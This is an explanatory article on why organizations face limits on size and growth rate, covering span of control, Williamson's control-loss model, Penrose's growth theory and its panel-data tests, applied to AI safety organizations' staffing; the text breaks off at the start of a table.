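# Absorptive Capacity, Span of Control and Brooks's Law: Theories of What Limits an Organization's Growth

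## What limits how fast or how large an organization can grow

Several bodies of research try to explain why an organization cannot usefully add people or spend money faster than it can integrate them. They come from management, economics, software engineering and the study of science, and the oldest goes back about a century. In recent years, people who run and fund AI safety organizations (groups doing research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm) have borrowed some of the vocabulary, such as "absorptive capacity" and "management bottleneck", often without saying which kind of limit they mean.

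An organization has reached its size limit when one more person would add nothing, no matter when that person arrived. A rate limit restricts how fast an organization can grow, whatever size it eventually reaches. For example, an organization could make good use of twice its present staff, but not by next spring. An organization at its size limit has to reorganize or leave further growth to others, while one at its rate limit mostly has to wait. A funder who confuses the two may permanently turn away a group that only needed another year.

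### Average output and the output of one more person

Falling output per person is usually not evidence that an organization has grown too big, as an example shows. In a hypothetical research group, each person working alone would produce 10 units of work a year. Every pair of colleagues has to keep each other informed, which reduces each one's output by 0.1 units.

| People in the group | Total output | Average per person | Added by the next hire |
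|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91 | 9.1 | 8 |
| 20 | 162 | 8.1 | 6 |
| 30 | 213 | 7.1 | 4 |
| 40 | 244 | 6.1 | 2 |
| 50 | 255 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 60 | 246 | 4.1 | −2 |

Each hire lowers average output per person, but total output rises until the group has 50 people, each producing about half of what they could alone. The twenty-first person produces 8 units, the same as everyone else, but reduces the output of each of the other twenty by 0.1 units, or 2 in total, so the group gains 6. The fifty-first person produces 5 units but reduces the combined output of the other fifty by 5, so the group gains nothing.

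Marginal output is the output that one more person adds. A group reaches its size limit when marginal output falls to zero or, if it pays salaries, when the value of that output falls below the cost of the hire. If a person costs as much as 4 units of work are worth, this group should stop growing at about 30 people. Average output per person does not reveal either point, so a study that finds lower output per head in larger groups does not show that those groups are too large.

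### Adjustment cost

That table doesn't account for time, so a group of 40 produces 244 units whether it reached that size in a month or in ten years. Explaining a limit on the rate of growth also requires the idea of adjustment cost, which is the output an organization loses because it is changing size, as distinct from the cost of running at the new size.

*Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) reviewed what economists knew about the costs of changing a firm's workforce or machinery, and distinguished net costs from gross costs. Net costs depend on the change in headcount, and include rearranging everybody's assignments when a team expands. Gross costs depend on the flow of people in and out, and include advertising, screening, training and severance pay. A laboratory that loses five researchers and hires five others therefore has gross costs, such as training,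 even though its headcount is unchanged.

Much of this cost never appears in the accounts. When senior staff stop their own work to teach a newcomer, for example, the accounts don't record the work they would have done. Agency fees and severance pay are easier to record, and even these are large. Some of the studies that Hamermesh and Pfann reviewed put these visible costs as high as a year's pay for the average worker, and found that they rise steeply with skill. Hamermesh and Pfann called these conclusions "extremely tentative", which seems right for a handful of accounting exercises, but the findings suggest that hiring researchers is especially expensive.

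An adjustment cost does not by itself create a rate limit. If every hire cost the same to bring in, an organization that meant to double might as well do it in a week. Speed matters where the cost per hire climbs with the number of people hired at once. The formula that economists have mostly used has this property:

C = ½ b (ΔX)²

Here ΔX is the change in the number of workers over some period, and b is a positive constant that sets how much output is lost for a change of a given size. Suppose b is 0.2 for the invented group and it wants to grow from 20 people to 40. Hiring all 20 in one year loses 40 units of output, about a quarter of what the group was producing. Hiring five a year for four years loses 2.5 units a year, or 10 altogether. Slower hiring reduces this loss, but the group goes without the later arrivals' work while it waits, so the best pace is a compromise between the two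 losses.

The squared formula has less support than its popularity suggests. According to Hamermesh and Pfann, Charles Holt and colleagues arrived at it in 1960 by watching how one paint manufacturer made its decisions. They offered it as a first approximation and noted that hiring and layoffs need not cost the same. Later economists kept the formula, probably because the algebra is convenient, but forgot the caveats. By the time of Hamermesh and Pfann's 1996 review, data on individual firms weighed against the formula, and the review judged it inferior to the alternatives.

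If writing the advertisement, running the interviews and preparing an induction course take about as much effort for one recruit as for six, an organization saves effort by hiring in batches instead of growing slowly and steadily. Whether there is a limit on the rate of growth, and how tight it is, depends on how the adjustment cost changes with the number of people hired at once, which should be measured case by case.

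### Training, supervision and coordination

Nearly all the theories are based on three demands that new people make on others' time: existing staff must train them, managers must supervise them, and everyone must coordinate with everyone else. These demands change in different ways as an organization grows.

Newcomers take up other people's time only until they know the job, and before long they can train the next arrivals. The training burden therefore depends on the number of newcomers per incumbent, and a group of 40 can take in ten people about as easily as a group of 20 can take in five. This makes training a limit on an organization's rate of growth rather than on its size. The economist Edith Penrose gave the rate limit its classic form in 1959. Michie and Oughton (2024), in *Edith Penrose’s influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, recount that she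 wanted to know whether something in the nature of any firm necessarily limited its rate of growth. Part of her answer was that new staff, especially managers, lack knowledge of the particular firm and need time to acquire it. She doubted that large firms must become unmanageable. Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose’s ‘The Theory of the Growth of the Firm’ Fifty Years*, writes that on her account there is no limit to a firm's size, "but only to its rate of growth".

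Employees need supervision for as long as they do the job, so a manager who has time for only eight people will not have time for sixteen later. Organizations usually respond by appointing more managers, and then managers over those managers. The limit therefore applies first to the unit under one person, and it limits the size of the whole organization only if the extra layers are themselves costly. The need for supervision can also limit how fast an organization grows. If only people with years of experience inside the organization can manage its work, the supply of managers grows slowly, and spending more money does little to speed it up.

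Coordination is also a permanent burden, and it can grow faster than headcount. Doubling a group from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who might need to talk from 45 to 190. The hypothetical group above reached its size limit for this reason alone. Real organizations rarely fare so badly because they divide the work so that most pairs never need to talk, though how well they can do this depends on the work.

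The theories combine these channels in different ways, and some of the placements below are rough.

| Theory | Main channel | Limit it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Span of control: one manager can direct only so many people | Supervision | Size, of the unit under one manager |
| Penrose's theory of firm growth: experienced managers must integrate newcomers | Training and supervision | Rate |
| Absorptive capacity for money: returns fall when a recipient is short of people who can put funds to use | Supervision | Rate |
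| Absorptive capacity for knowledge: what an organization can learn depends on what it already knows | Training, loosely | Rate |
| Stage models: growth leads to crises that force a change in management | Supervision and coordination | Size, under each style of management |
| Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later | Training and coordination | Both |
| Studies of new hires: recruits need time and help to reach normal output | Training | Rate |
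| Knowledge hierarchies: experts handle the problems that workers cannot solve | Supervision | Size, of the team one expert can serve |
| Studies of research groups: output per person may fall as a group grows | Coordination and supervision | Size |

### AI safety organizations and their workforce

The organizations that now use this vocabulary vary widely. Some are independent nonprofits, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have harmful aims. Others are university groups built around one professor, teams inside AI companies, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or investor-funded start-ups. Their technical work includes testing models, training them to behave as intended, and working out what goes on inside them (interpretability). The field also includes policy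 institutes, advocacy groups and programs that train newcomers.

The independent groups depend mostly on grants from a small number of funders. The foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplies more than half of the philanthropic total. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names as sources employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation, and the donors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, and suspects that the two donors' wealth also depends heavily on AI. If so, a slump in the value of AI companies would reduce most of the field's income at once. Groups that had just trained new staff would then have to let some of them go and would lose the money spent on training them.

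The most detailed count of the workforce, from September 2025, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom about 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The technical list had 70 entries and the second list had between 45 and 50, with a few organizations on both. Of the 70 technical entries, 55 had ten people or fewer, and the median was five. At that size, one hire increases the staff by 20 percent, and if an existing employee spends a month training the newcomer, a fifth of the original staff is away from research for that month.

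There is no comparable count for 2026. The closest is a round figure from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity. The August 2026 online version of its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number of people working on AI alignment and control at "probably around 1,000", and the number working on each of many other AI risks in the tens. Alignment and control correspond roughly to the technical side of the 2025 count, so the increase from 600 to 1,000 could reflect growth, but it could just as easily reflect a looser definition. Three years earlier, Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people for the whole field, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. If the true number in 2023 was near the top of that range, the field has hardly grown since.

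All these figures are probably too low. The compiler of the 2025 count looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an educated guess for each organization. That method misses people who do safety research without calling it that, or who do it at organizations not identified with safety. University researchers are the largest such group. An automated sort of papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026 found 954 on AI safety with retrievable full text, of which only 150 had a verified tie to a known safety organization or funder. The count also includes very few Chinese institutes.

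Safety staffing inside the companies is also hard to measure. The 2025 count listed 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimated, from how AI companies staff their work, that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. That is still very few, but a full airliner holds two or three times the 85 people counted at these three companies. The count also seems to omit trainees, and research fellowships alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. It errs the other way too, because it includes staff at some broad institutes who work mainly on other subjects. One critic noticed that each new edition also raised the figures for past years, and estimated from this that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

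The 2025 count also included growth rates of 24 percent a year for the number of technical organizations and 21 percent for the number of people in them. The compiler had no record of past headcounts, so the calculation used each organization's 2025 headcount for every year since it opened. Google DeepMind, for instance, has 30 safety researchers in the data for 2010, the year it began. All the growth in the series therefore comes from new organizations opening, so the rates don't measure how fast a single AI safety group can take on people.

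## Span of control, from the 1920s to flat firms

The oldest of these theories concerns span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Soldiers were arguing about it before there was much management literature. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general, wrote in 1921 that the average brain works best when it handles "from three to six other brains". He thought a boss with two deputies would not have enough to do, while six would fill a ten-hour day. As a warning, he cited a politician who ran munitions for a time, gave seventeen subordinates direct access and nearly died of overwork. He proposed groups of three near the top of an army, where each subordinate carries a lot of responsibility, and groups of six near the bottom.

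Business people were reaching similar numbers by rule of thumb. Around 1922 the president of General Electric had eight or nine people reporting to him, thought this was too many, and was reorganizing to cut the number to four or five. Lyndall Urwick, a British management consultant, later made it a rule that a manager should supervise no more than five, or at most six, subordinates if their work interlocks.

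### Graicunas's count

V. A. Graicunas, another consultant, tried in 1933 to show why the number had to be so small. *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937) reprinted his paper. Graicunas thought that managers underestimate their load because they count only their subordinates. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, Graicunas counted six relationships. Two are Tom's relationships with each man individually. Two more are his dealings with Dick when Harry is present and with Harry when Dick is present, since each behaves differently around the other. The last two are Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick, which matter when they have to work together in Tom's absence.

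For n subordinates, the count has three parts. There are n direct relationships. There are n(n − 1) cross relationships, because each subordinate has a view of each of the others. The group relationships take a little more work. Graicunas counted every possible group of two or more, once for each member. Any one subordinate belongs to 2ⁿ/2 possible groups, since each of the other n − 1 people is either in or out, but one of these "groups" is the subordinate alone. So each subordinate adds 2ⁿ/2 − 1, and all of them together add n(2ⁿ/2 − 1). The total is

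n + n(n − 1) + n(2ⁿ/2 − 1) = n(2ⁿ/2 + n − 1)

Five subordinates give 5 + 20 + 75 = 100 relationships, and six give 6 + 30 + 186 = 222. Graicunas concluded that a manager should have at most five subordinates and most probably only four, except where the work is routine.

The arithmetic is right, but it counts relationships that could exist, and most of them take up nobody's time. Six people can form 57 groups of two or more, and few managers ever meet more than a handful of these. If each relationship took a manager one minute a week, six subordinates would take 3.7 hours, which sounds reasonable. Twelve subordinates, which plenty of managers have, would take 412 hours, more than twice as many as a week contains.

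Graicunas knew that some relationships were more demanding than others, but he admitted that he could not weight them and chose the most inclusive count as the safest. He also tried counting each pair and each group only once, which gives 41 relationships for five subordinates and 78 for six. His cut-off is a worse problem, because he assumed that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships, which are exactly the numbers for four subordinates. He therefore assumed the limit of four or five rather than deriving it from the formula.

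His remarks on exceptions have held up better. Cross relationships matter only where one person's work affects another's, so a head office can direct many scattered branches that have little to do with one another. The commander of a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three led similar brigades that did not regularly deal with each other.

### Fewer subordinates, more layers

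The political scientist Herbert Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, objected that the rule had an equally plausible opposite. He thought the accepted principles of administration, like proverbs, tended to come in contradictory pairs. Managers should have few subordinates, but a matter should also pass through as few levels as possible before somebody acts on it. These principles conflict in a large organization because, if every manager has only a few subordinates, a question between two people in different branches has to go up through several levels to reach a boss they share, and the answer has to come back down.

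Simon made the point with two invented reports on a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees answer to the health officer, who is overwhelmed by detail, so the report recommends appointing a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, the department already has both, but approvals are slow and some of the best-trained people spend their time on overhead, so the report recommends abolishing the two posts and having nine people answer to the health officer. Each report is convincing when read alone. Simon complained that people had proposed spans of three, five and even eleven without explaining why. The complaint was slightly unfair to Graicunas, who did explain his number, though his explanation doesn't hold up.

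Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, consider an organization with 600 production workers. With a span of four, it needs 202 supervisors in five layers, and with a span of five, it needs 150 in four layers. N workers with a span of s need roughly N/(s − 1) supervisors. For a given span, the ratio of supervisors to workers is therefore about the same in large and small organizations, so supervisors' pay alone can't explain why an organization would have to stop growing.

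*The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models the choice of span as a trade-off between the wages of extra managers and the losses from slow decisions. The model implies that spans should widen toward the bottom of the hierarchy, much as Hamilton had recommended. The spans at different levels become more alike as speed becomes more important relative to wages.

### Williamson's model of control loss

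In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed that layers of hierarchy limit an organization's size because control gets worse with each one. According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), he drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or a picture along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Williamson argued that orders going down a hierarchy and information coming up it degrade in a similar way, even when everyone is honest and wants the same thing.

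Oliver Williamson defined control, α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every step, an organization with n levels carries out αⁿ⁻¹ of what the person at the top intended. If α is 0.9, an organization with three levels carries out 81 percent of those intentions, and one with five levels carries out about 66 percent.

A simplified version of the model shows how this limits size. In it, every manager has five subordinates, α is 0.9 and everyone earns the same wage. A worker who did exactly what the top manager wanted would produce work worth twice that wage. The money columns below are in units of one wage.

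| Levels | Production workers | All staff | Intent carried out | Value of output | Left after wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 90% | 9 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 | 31 | 81% | 40.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 125 | 156 | 73% | 182.3 | 26.3 |
| 5 | 625 | 781 | 66% | 820.1 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 59% | 3,690.6 | −215.4 |

The surplus is largest at five levels and 781 people. With a sixth level, the average worker produces less than it costs to employ and supervise them. Williamson's own version also had pay rising with rank and included non-wage costs, but the mechanism is the same.

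The best size depends heavily on α. In this example, it falls from 781 people to 6 if α is 0.8 instead of 0.9, and rises to 488,281 if α is 0.95. Nobody could measure α precisely enough to choose between these sizes, so the model is good evidence that control loss could limit an organization's size, but it is almost useless for predicting the limit.

It does make Simon's dilemma more precise. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager has ten subordinates, and four if each has five. At 90 percent control per step, the three-level organization carries out 81 percent of the top manager's intent. The four-level organization has an extra step, so it does better only if control per step rises above about 93 percent. This is possible because a manager with five subordinates can give each of them more time.

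The economists Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit depends on how supervision works, and that it disappears if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and go further than Williamson, arguing that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, whatever its size. In their simulation of one boss and one worker, control collapsed within 100 rounds of decisions in eight runs out of ten. But control did not collapse in their earlier version, in which the worker's answers were as good as the boss's questions. It collapsed after they changed the equation so that poor questions led to disproportionately poor answers. They had some experimental grounds for the change, but not enough to support a conclusion about all organizations.

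The closest thing to a large test is Canbäck's doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002). Canbäck analyzed the 784 largest US manufacturers in 1998 using structural equation models, which estimate several linked relationships at once. He examined four problems that might grow with firm size: employees lose sight of what their work is for, senior managers lose touch with those below, pay follows rank and tenure more than merit, and messages get distorted between layers. All four increased with size, and together they were associated with slower growth and, less strongly, with lower profits.

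Economies of scale, a divisional structure and a focus on the core business had the opposite effect. In a summary for managers, available from Tellusant, Canbäck reports that all these influences together explain up to 42 percent of the variation in growth and 64 percent of the variation in profitability. Those percentages cover the benefits of size as well as the drawbacks, so they don't show how much damage the extra layers did. Canbäck also tested Williamson's broader theory of 1975 and 1985 rather than the 1967 formula, and used data from a single period. The results are decent evidence that being very large has drawbacks for a firm, but they don't cover organizations of 10 or 50 people.

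### Spans in real organizations

Joan Woodward, a British sociologist, did the first well-known survey of spans in the 1950s, among manufacturers in south Essex. (Meier and Bohte put the sample at more than 200 firms, while Pocketbook, a management website, puts it at 100.) She sorted the firms into those that made single items or small batches to order, as shipbuilders do, those that mass-produced goods, and those that ran continuous processes, as chemical plants do.

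Chief executives had a median of six direct subordinates, in line with Urwick's rule, though some had twelve. First-line supervisors in mass production far exceeded the rule, with about 50 workers each and as many as 90 in some cases. Spans were narrower in firms that built to order and in process plants. Collins and Hull (1986), who studied 95 manufacturers in New Jersey, report in *Technology and Span of Control* that later researchers often found the same hump-shaped pattern.

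Woodward also reported that the successful firms of each type had spans close to the average for that type. Meier and Bohte tested this in 678 Texas school districts, using data for 1994 to 1997. The average district had 13.8 teachers per administrator, and the range was 3 to 30.5. They predicted each district's spans from its size, staffing and pupils, and found that districts near the prediction had slightly worse test scores than those further from it. Districts with wider spans had higher scores, even after controls for poverty, race, class size, spending and teachers' pay and experience.

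The effect was small. Five more teachers per administrator were associated with an average test score about half a point higher. The direction of cause is also unclear, since a district with few problems may get by with fewer administrators. Car plants seem to show the opposite. *Managing span of control efficiency and effectiveness*, a study of Chrysler, Ford and General Motors, found that output measures worsened as spans widened. The difference might be because an experienced teacher works alone for most of the day, while a mistake on an assembly line quickly affects the next worker.

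In the 1990s, many managers believed that removing supervisors would empower frontline staff. Jody Hoffer Gittell, a management researcher, expected to find that airlines with good teamwork needed fewer supervisors, but she found the reverse. Her 2001 paper, *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, reports that smaller spans improved performance by improving how frontline workers dealt with one another. According to Gittell's *Engaging Co-Workers in Relational Leadership*, supervisors of airport staff had an average of 33.8 workers each at American Airlines and 8.7 at Southwest.

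Supervisors at the two airlines also did different jobs. At American, they mostly monitored delays and worked out which group to blame. One said they only had time "to focus on the bad apples". Southwest's supervisors loaded bags alongside their staff and, after a delay, asked what had happened and how to avoid it next time.

For twelve months, Gittell followed flight departures at nine sites belonging to four airlines (*Labor-Management Relationships*, 2016). She surveyed workers in twelve occupations, from pilots to caterers, about how well they communicated and whether they shared goals and respected each other's work. Sites that scored one standard deviation higher on this measure of coordination had customer complaints 0.64 standard deviations lower and staff time per passenger 0.42 standard deviations lower, after adjustment for the kinds of flights they handled. These figures don't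 directly measure the effect of span of control.

The study covered only nine sites, a small sample no matter how many months of data each one supplied. Two of the sites belonged to Southwest, which differed from its rivals in many ways besides its number of supervisors. The study gives good reason to think that a narrow span lets supervisors coach, but it can't show that American would have matched Southwest by hiring more supervisors.

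Meanwhile, large companies were getting flatter at the top. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf used records of jobs and reporting lines at more than 300 large US companies in *The Flattening Firm* (2006). They found that the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven in 1998, while the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter. This is the exchange Simon described, and many companies evidently thought it worth making, though that doesn't prove they were right.

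The most recent figures come from the polling company Gallup. Harter, in *Span of Control*, reports that the mean number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, nearly 50 percent more than in 2013, but the median has stayed at about five or six. While 37 percent of managers have fewer than five reports and 66 percent have fewer than ten, 13 percent have 25 or more, and these large teams pull up the mean. Since each has at least 25 people, they must include over a quarter of all the employees. So the typical manager still has a span that Urwick would have approved of, but a large minority of workers have a boss with far too many subordinates by his standard.

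### A manager's time budget

These findings are easier to reconcile if a workable span is simply the number of people a manager has time for. In a basic version,

s = (H − R − F) / t

where s is the span, H is the manager's working hours per week, R is the hours spent on hands-on work, and F is the hours that go to planning, hiring and other duties that don't depend on the number of reports. The hours that each report needs are t. Luis Garicano's later formula for span, which belongs to the theory of knowledge hierarchies, derives t from how often people bring up problems they cannot solve.

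In Gallup's US survey, 97 percent of managers did some hands-on work, and the median manager spent 40 percent of the week on it. Those above 40 percent tended to have small teams, nearly half of them with fewer than five people. These managers were also less engaged in their jobs, especially when they had many reports. Engagement measures how people feel about their work, so their lower engagement doesn't show that their teams produced less.

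The value of t depends partly on how similar workers' jobs are and how skilled the workers are. When people do similar jobs, a manager can solve a problem once and tell everyone, which is probably how a supervisor in Woodward's factories coped with 50 workers. The Texas school districts with a more varied mix of teachers, aides and support staff had clearly narrower spans. Districts with more experienced teachers had wider spans and those with higher turnover had narrower ones, but the differences were slight: ten percentage points more turnover went with only 0.27 fewer teachers per administrator.

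Checking takes much less time than coaching. A supervisor can read a delay report for 34 people in a morning, but helping each of them improve would take all week. Harter suggests 15 to 30 minutes of useful feedback per person per week. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received such feedback were engaged, compared with one in four of the rest, and team size made little difference. But engaged employees may simply judge their managers more kindly, and Gallup sells tools for selecting and training managers. Half an hour a week also seems short for anyone learning a difficult job. Fortune (2026) reports that coaching for people early in their careers is among the first things cut when a boss has twelve direct reports instead of six.

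A manager who works 40 hours a week, with 20 spent on research and 8 on fixed duties, has 12 left for supervision. The table shows the largest span that fits in those 12 hours, first for people whose projects are separate and then for people whose work interlocks. Interlocking work adds 12 minutes of supervision a week for every pair of direct reports, with pairs counted as in Brooks's law. All the hours are illustrative.

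| What each person needs | Hours per person | Separate projects | Interlocking work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check of finished work | 0.5 | 24 | 9 |
| Regular advice for an experienced researcher | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Coaching for someone with some experience | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Close training for a beginner | 3 | 4 | 3 |

With the same manager and the same 12 hours, the span ranges from 3 to 24. Interlocking work reduces the span a lot for a manager who only checks results but only a little for one who coaches, because coaching uses up the hours before there are many pairs to look after. The calculation may be wrong to add time for each pair, though. Gittell cites earlier research in which supervisors of interdependent workers did not spend noticeably more time coordinating them. The workers coordinated among themselves, and supervisors helped by building shared goals and explaining how the work was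 going. If that is right, interdependence mainly raises the hours each person needs from the manager.

The manager's own research is usually the easiest thing to change. For interlocking work at two hours a person, a manager who does research for half the week can supervise five people. Cutting research to a quarter of the week raises the span to eight, because supervision time goes from 12 hours to 22. Raising research to 60 percent lowers the span to three. With half-time research, five people use all 12 hours of supervision time, so a sixth would take three hours a week from the manager's research, two for coaching and one for the five new pairs. Hiring that person is worthwhile if their work is worth more than their pay plus the three hours of research the manager gives up.

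## Penrose's limit on the rate of growth, 1959, and its tests

A manager with too many people can pass some of them to a new manager, if the organization has one ready. Edith Penrose's book *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) explains why organizations often don't. Penrose drew on a close study of Hercules Powder, an American maker of explosives and chemicals. According to Michie and Oughton, she planned to include the study in the book but published it separately a year later. Penrose said afterwards that most economists of the time wrote about a firm that "had no 'insides'", and that a theory of growth had to include them.

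### Penrose's argument

In Penrose's view, a firm needs managers who know about and approve everything important it does, even if they leave the details to others. Working as a team over the years, these managers learn how the firm works and how their colleagues think, and much of this knowledge is useful nowhere else. Even able people hired from outside won't have this experience when they arrive.

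A firm has to turn recruits into experienced managers itself, which takes up the time of the managers it already has. Mahoney, in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, summarizes Penrose's point that a firm needs all its existing managers "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel". A manual would not save much of this time. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* that a firm's way of making decisions is too complex to write down as a blueprint, so newcomers learn it by working on real plans alongside the people who made them.

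The number of experienced managers at the start of a period therefore limits how much the firm can expand during it. If a firm hires beyond this limit, its people won't have enough experience of the firm and of each other, and its efficiency will suffer.

The limit loosens as people learn. After a new factory has run for a while, its problems are familiar and routines handle many of them, so the managers who planned it have time to spare. By then the recruits are experienced too. Their knowledge is worth more inside the firm than outside, which gives the firm a good reason to use the spare time on another expansion, and within a few years the managers who held growth back are pushing for it. None of this depends on the firm's size, so Penrose's limit applies to how fast a firm can grow.

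She also made two assumptions that matter for the tests. She considered only firms with competent managers who wanted the firm to grow, and she assumed that there were always more opportunities outside the firm. Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, point out that the second assumption was natural for someone studying manufacturers in the 1950s. Firms also slow down because they run out of customers.

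Economists later used the argument to predict that a firm growing fast in one period would grow more slowly in the next, because its experienced managers would be busy integrating the newcomers. They called this the "Penrose effect."

### A growth-rate model

A simple model shows what the limit depends on. An organization has E experienced people. Running its current work takes a share r of their time, and each recruit needs a share t of one experienced person's time for a year. The time left for training is (1 − r)E, which is enough for (1 − r)E/t recruits. As a proportion of the experienced staff, growth therefore cannot exceed

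(1 − r)/t

If r is 0.8 and t is 0.4, the limit is 50 percent a year. A group of 20 experienced people has four person-years to spare each year, enough to train ten recruits, and a group of 200 can train 100.

The limit is sensitive to both numbers, and especially to how busy people already are:

| Time taken by current work | Recruit needs 0.2 of a person | Recruit needs 0.4 | Recruit needs 0.8 |
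|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200% | 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

When current work takes 90 percent of people's time instead of 80, the limit halves. If the group of 20 hires 15 people instead of ten, the recruits need six person-years of training but the group has only four available. It must either neglect two person-years of current work or give each recruit two-thirds of the help they need.

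Turnover lowers the limit. If four of the 20 leave each year, four of the ten recruits only replace them, and the group grows by 30 percent instead of 50. The limit is also lower when only some of the staff can train recruits, as is often the case. If just five of the 20 know enough, they have one person-year to spare between them, which is enough to train two or three recruits, or about 12 percent of the group.

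So far the model predicts a ceiling on growth but no Penrose effect. If recruits are fully experienced after a year, the group can grow by 50 percent a year indefinitely, from 20 to 30 to 45 and so on. If they need the same help for two years, the group can hire ten people in the first year but nobody in the second, because those ten still take up all the spare time. In the third year it has 30 experienced people and can hire 15. Growth alternates between 50 percent and zero, although the group could reach about the same size by growing a steady 22 percent a year. Fast growth therefore leads to slow growth only if training lasts longer than the period used to measure growth, or if the organization has hired more people than it can train.

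The limit is also purely a limit on rate only while r is constant. If extra layers of hierarchy make a larger organization harder to run, as Williamson thought, r rises towards 1 and the growth limit falls towards zero. When the growth limit reaches zero, the organization has reached its maximum size.

Economists built more general versions. In 1969 Hirofumi Uzawa turned Penrose's idea into a cost curve. If a firm has K units of capital and wants to add ΔK, it has to spend

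K φ(ΔK/K)

where φ is a function that gets steeper as the growth rate rises. A firm with 100 units of capital might have to spend 15 units to grow by 10 percent, but 40 to grow by 20 percent. The adjustment costs would be 5 units in the first case and 20 in the second.

Uzawa's curve fits Penrose's theory better than the squared formula for adjustment costs does. With the squared formula, a group of 200 that adds 100 people loses a hundred times as much output as a group of 20 that adds 10, though both grow by half. With Uzawa's curve, it loses ten times as much, in proportion to its size.

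Martin Slater's 1980 model stays closer to Penrose's reasoning. Slater treated managers with experience of the firm as the scarce input. The firm has to develop them itself, so its current managers limit what it can take on in any one period.

### Swedish and Dutch firms

Most tests of the Penrose effect ask whether a firm's growth last year predicts its growth this year. In its simplest form, the equation is

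gₜ = a + ρgₜ₋₁ + other influences

where gₜ is growth in year t and a is the firm's own typical growth rate. If ρ is negative, fast years tend to precede slow ones.

Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues (2011), in *Organic and Acquisitive Growth*, studied 11,525 Swedish firms from 1987 to 1996. They separated growth by hiring (organic growth) from growth by takeover. Their estimate of ρ for organic growth was −0.096, so a firm that grew ten percentage points faster one year grew about one point slower the next. Takeovers, by contrast, led to faster organic growth. They are an interesting case for Penrose's theory because the new staff arrive with managers who already know them, though somebody still has to combine the two firms.

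Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, repeated the study on 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. (The abstract gives 128,368 firms and ends the period in 2016, probably because it describes an earlier version.) They estimated ρ at −0.440, more than four times the Swedish figure. A firm that grew ten points faster in one year would grow over four points slower in the next.

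Takeovers also slowed organic growth in the following year but sped it up two to four years later. Penrose's theory predicts this order, since managers first have to integrate the new staff and then have more capacity than before. The effects were tiny, however, as ten more percentage points of growth by takeover reduced organic growth by 0.09 points in the short run and raised it by 0.21 points over four years. The gains looked largest when the two firms were in moderately related industries, but the differences between kinds of takeover were small compared with their standard errors.

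Lucini-Paioni and colleagues conclude that the Penrose effect is a robust limit that held from the 1950s to the 2010s. The takeover results give their conclusion some support. The figure of −0.440 is much weaker evidence than it looks, because their method would produce a negative number even if there were no limit.

### Nickell bias

The problem comes from fixed effects, a method that allows each firm its own typical growth rate by comparing each year's growth with the firm's average. Suppose a firm grows by 20 percent in one year out of four and not at all in the other three. Its average is 5 percent, so the good year is 15 points above average and every other year is 5 points below. The year after the good one looks slow, although nothing slowed the firm down. If the data covered twenty years, with still only one good year, the average would be 1 percent and the distortion would almost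 disappear.

The economist Stephen Nickell worked out the size of this bias in 1981. *Dynamic Panel Explorer*, an interactive teaching page, gives it as roughly −(1 + ρ)/T, where T is the number of years per firm, while the textbook chapter *IV and Dynamic Panel Data Models* gives −(1 + ρ)/(T − 1). Adding firms doesn't reduce it. The Dutch estimate has a standard error of only 0.005, but that measures random error and doesn't include bias.

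The Dutch study has 613,336 observations, or about 4.2 per firm. With T = 4, the first formula implies that a true value of −0.25 would be estimated as −0.44. The second implies that the true value could be as small as −0.16. By these formulas, bias accounts for between two-fifths and two-thirds of the published figure.

The results for different kinds of firm point the same way. If growth were pure chance, the first formula would give −1/T. The groups with the fewest years per firm should then have the most negative estimates, and they do:

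| Dutch firms | Observations per firm | Published estimate | Estimate if growth were pure chance |
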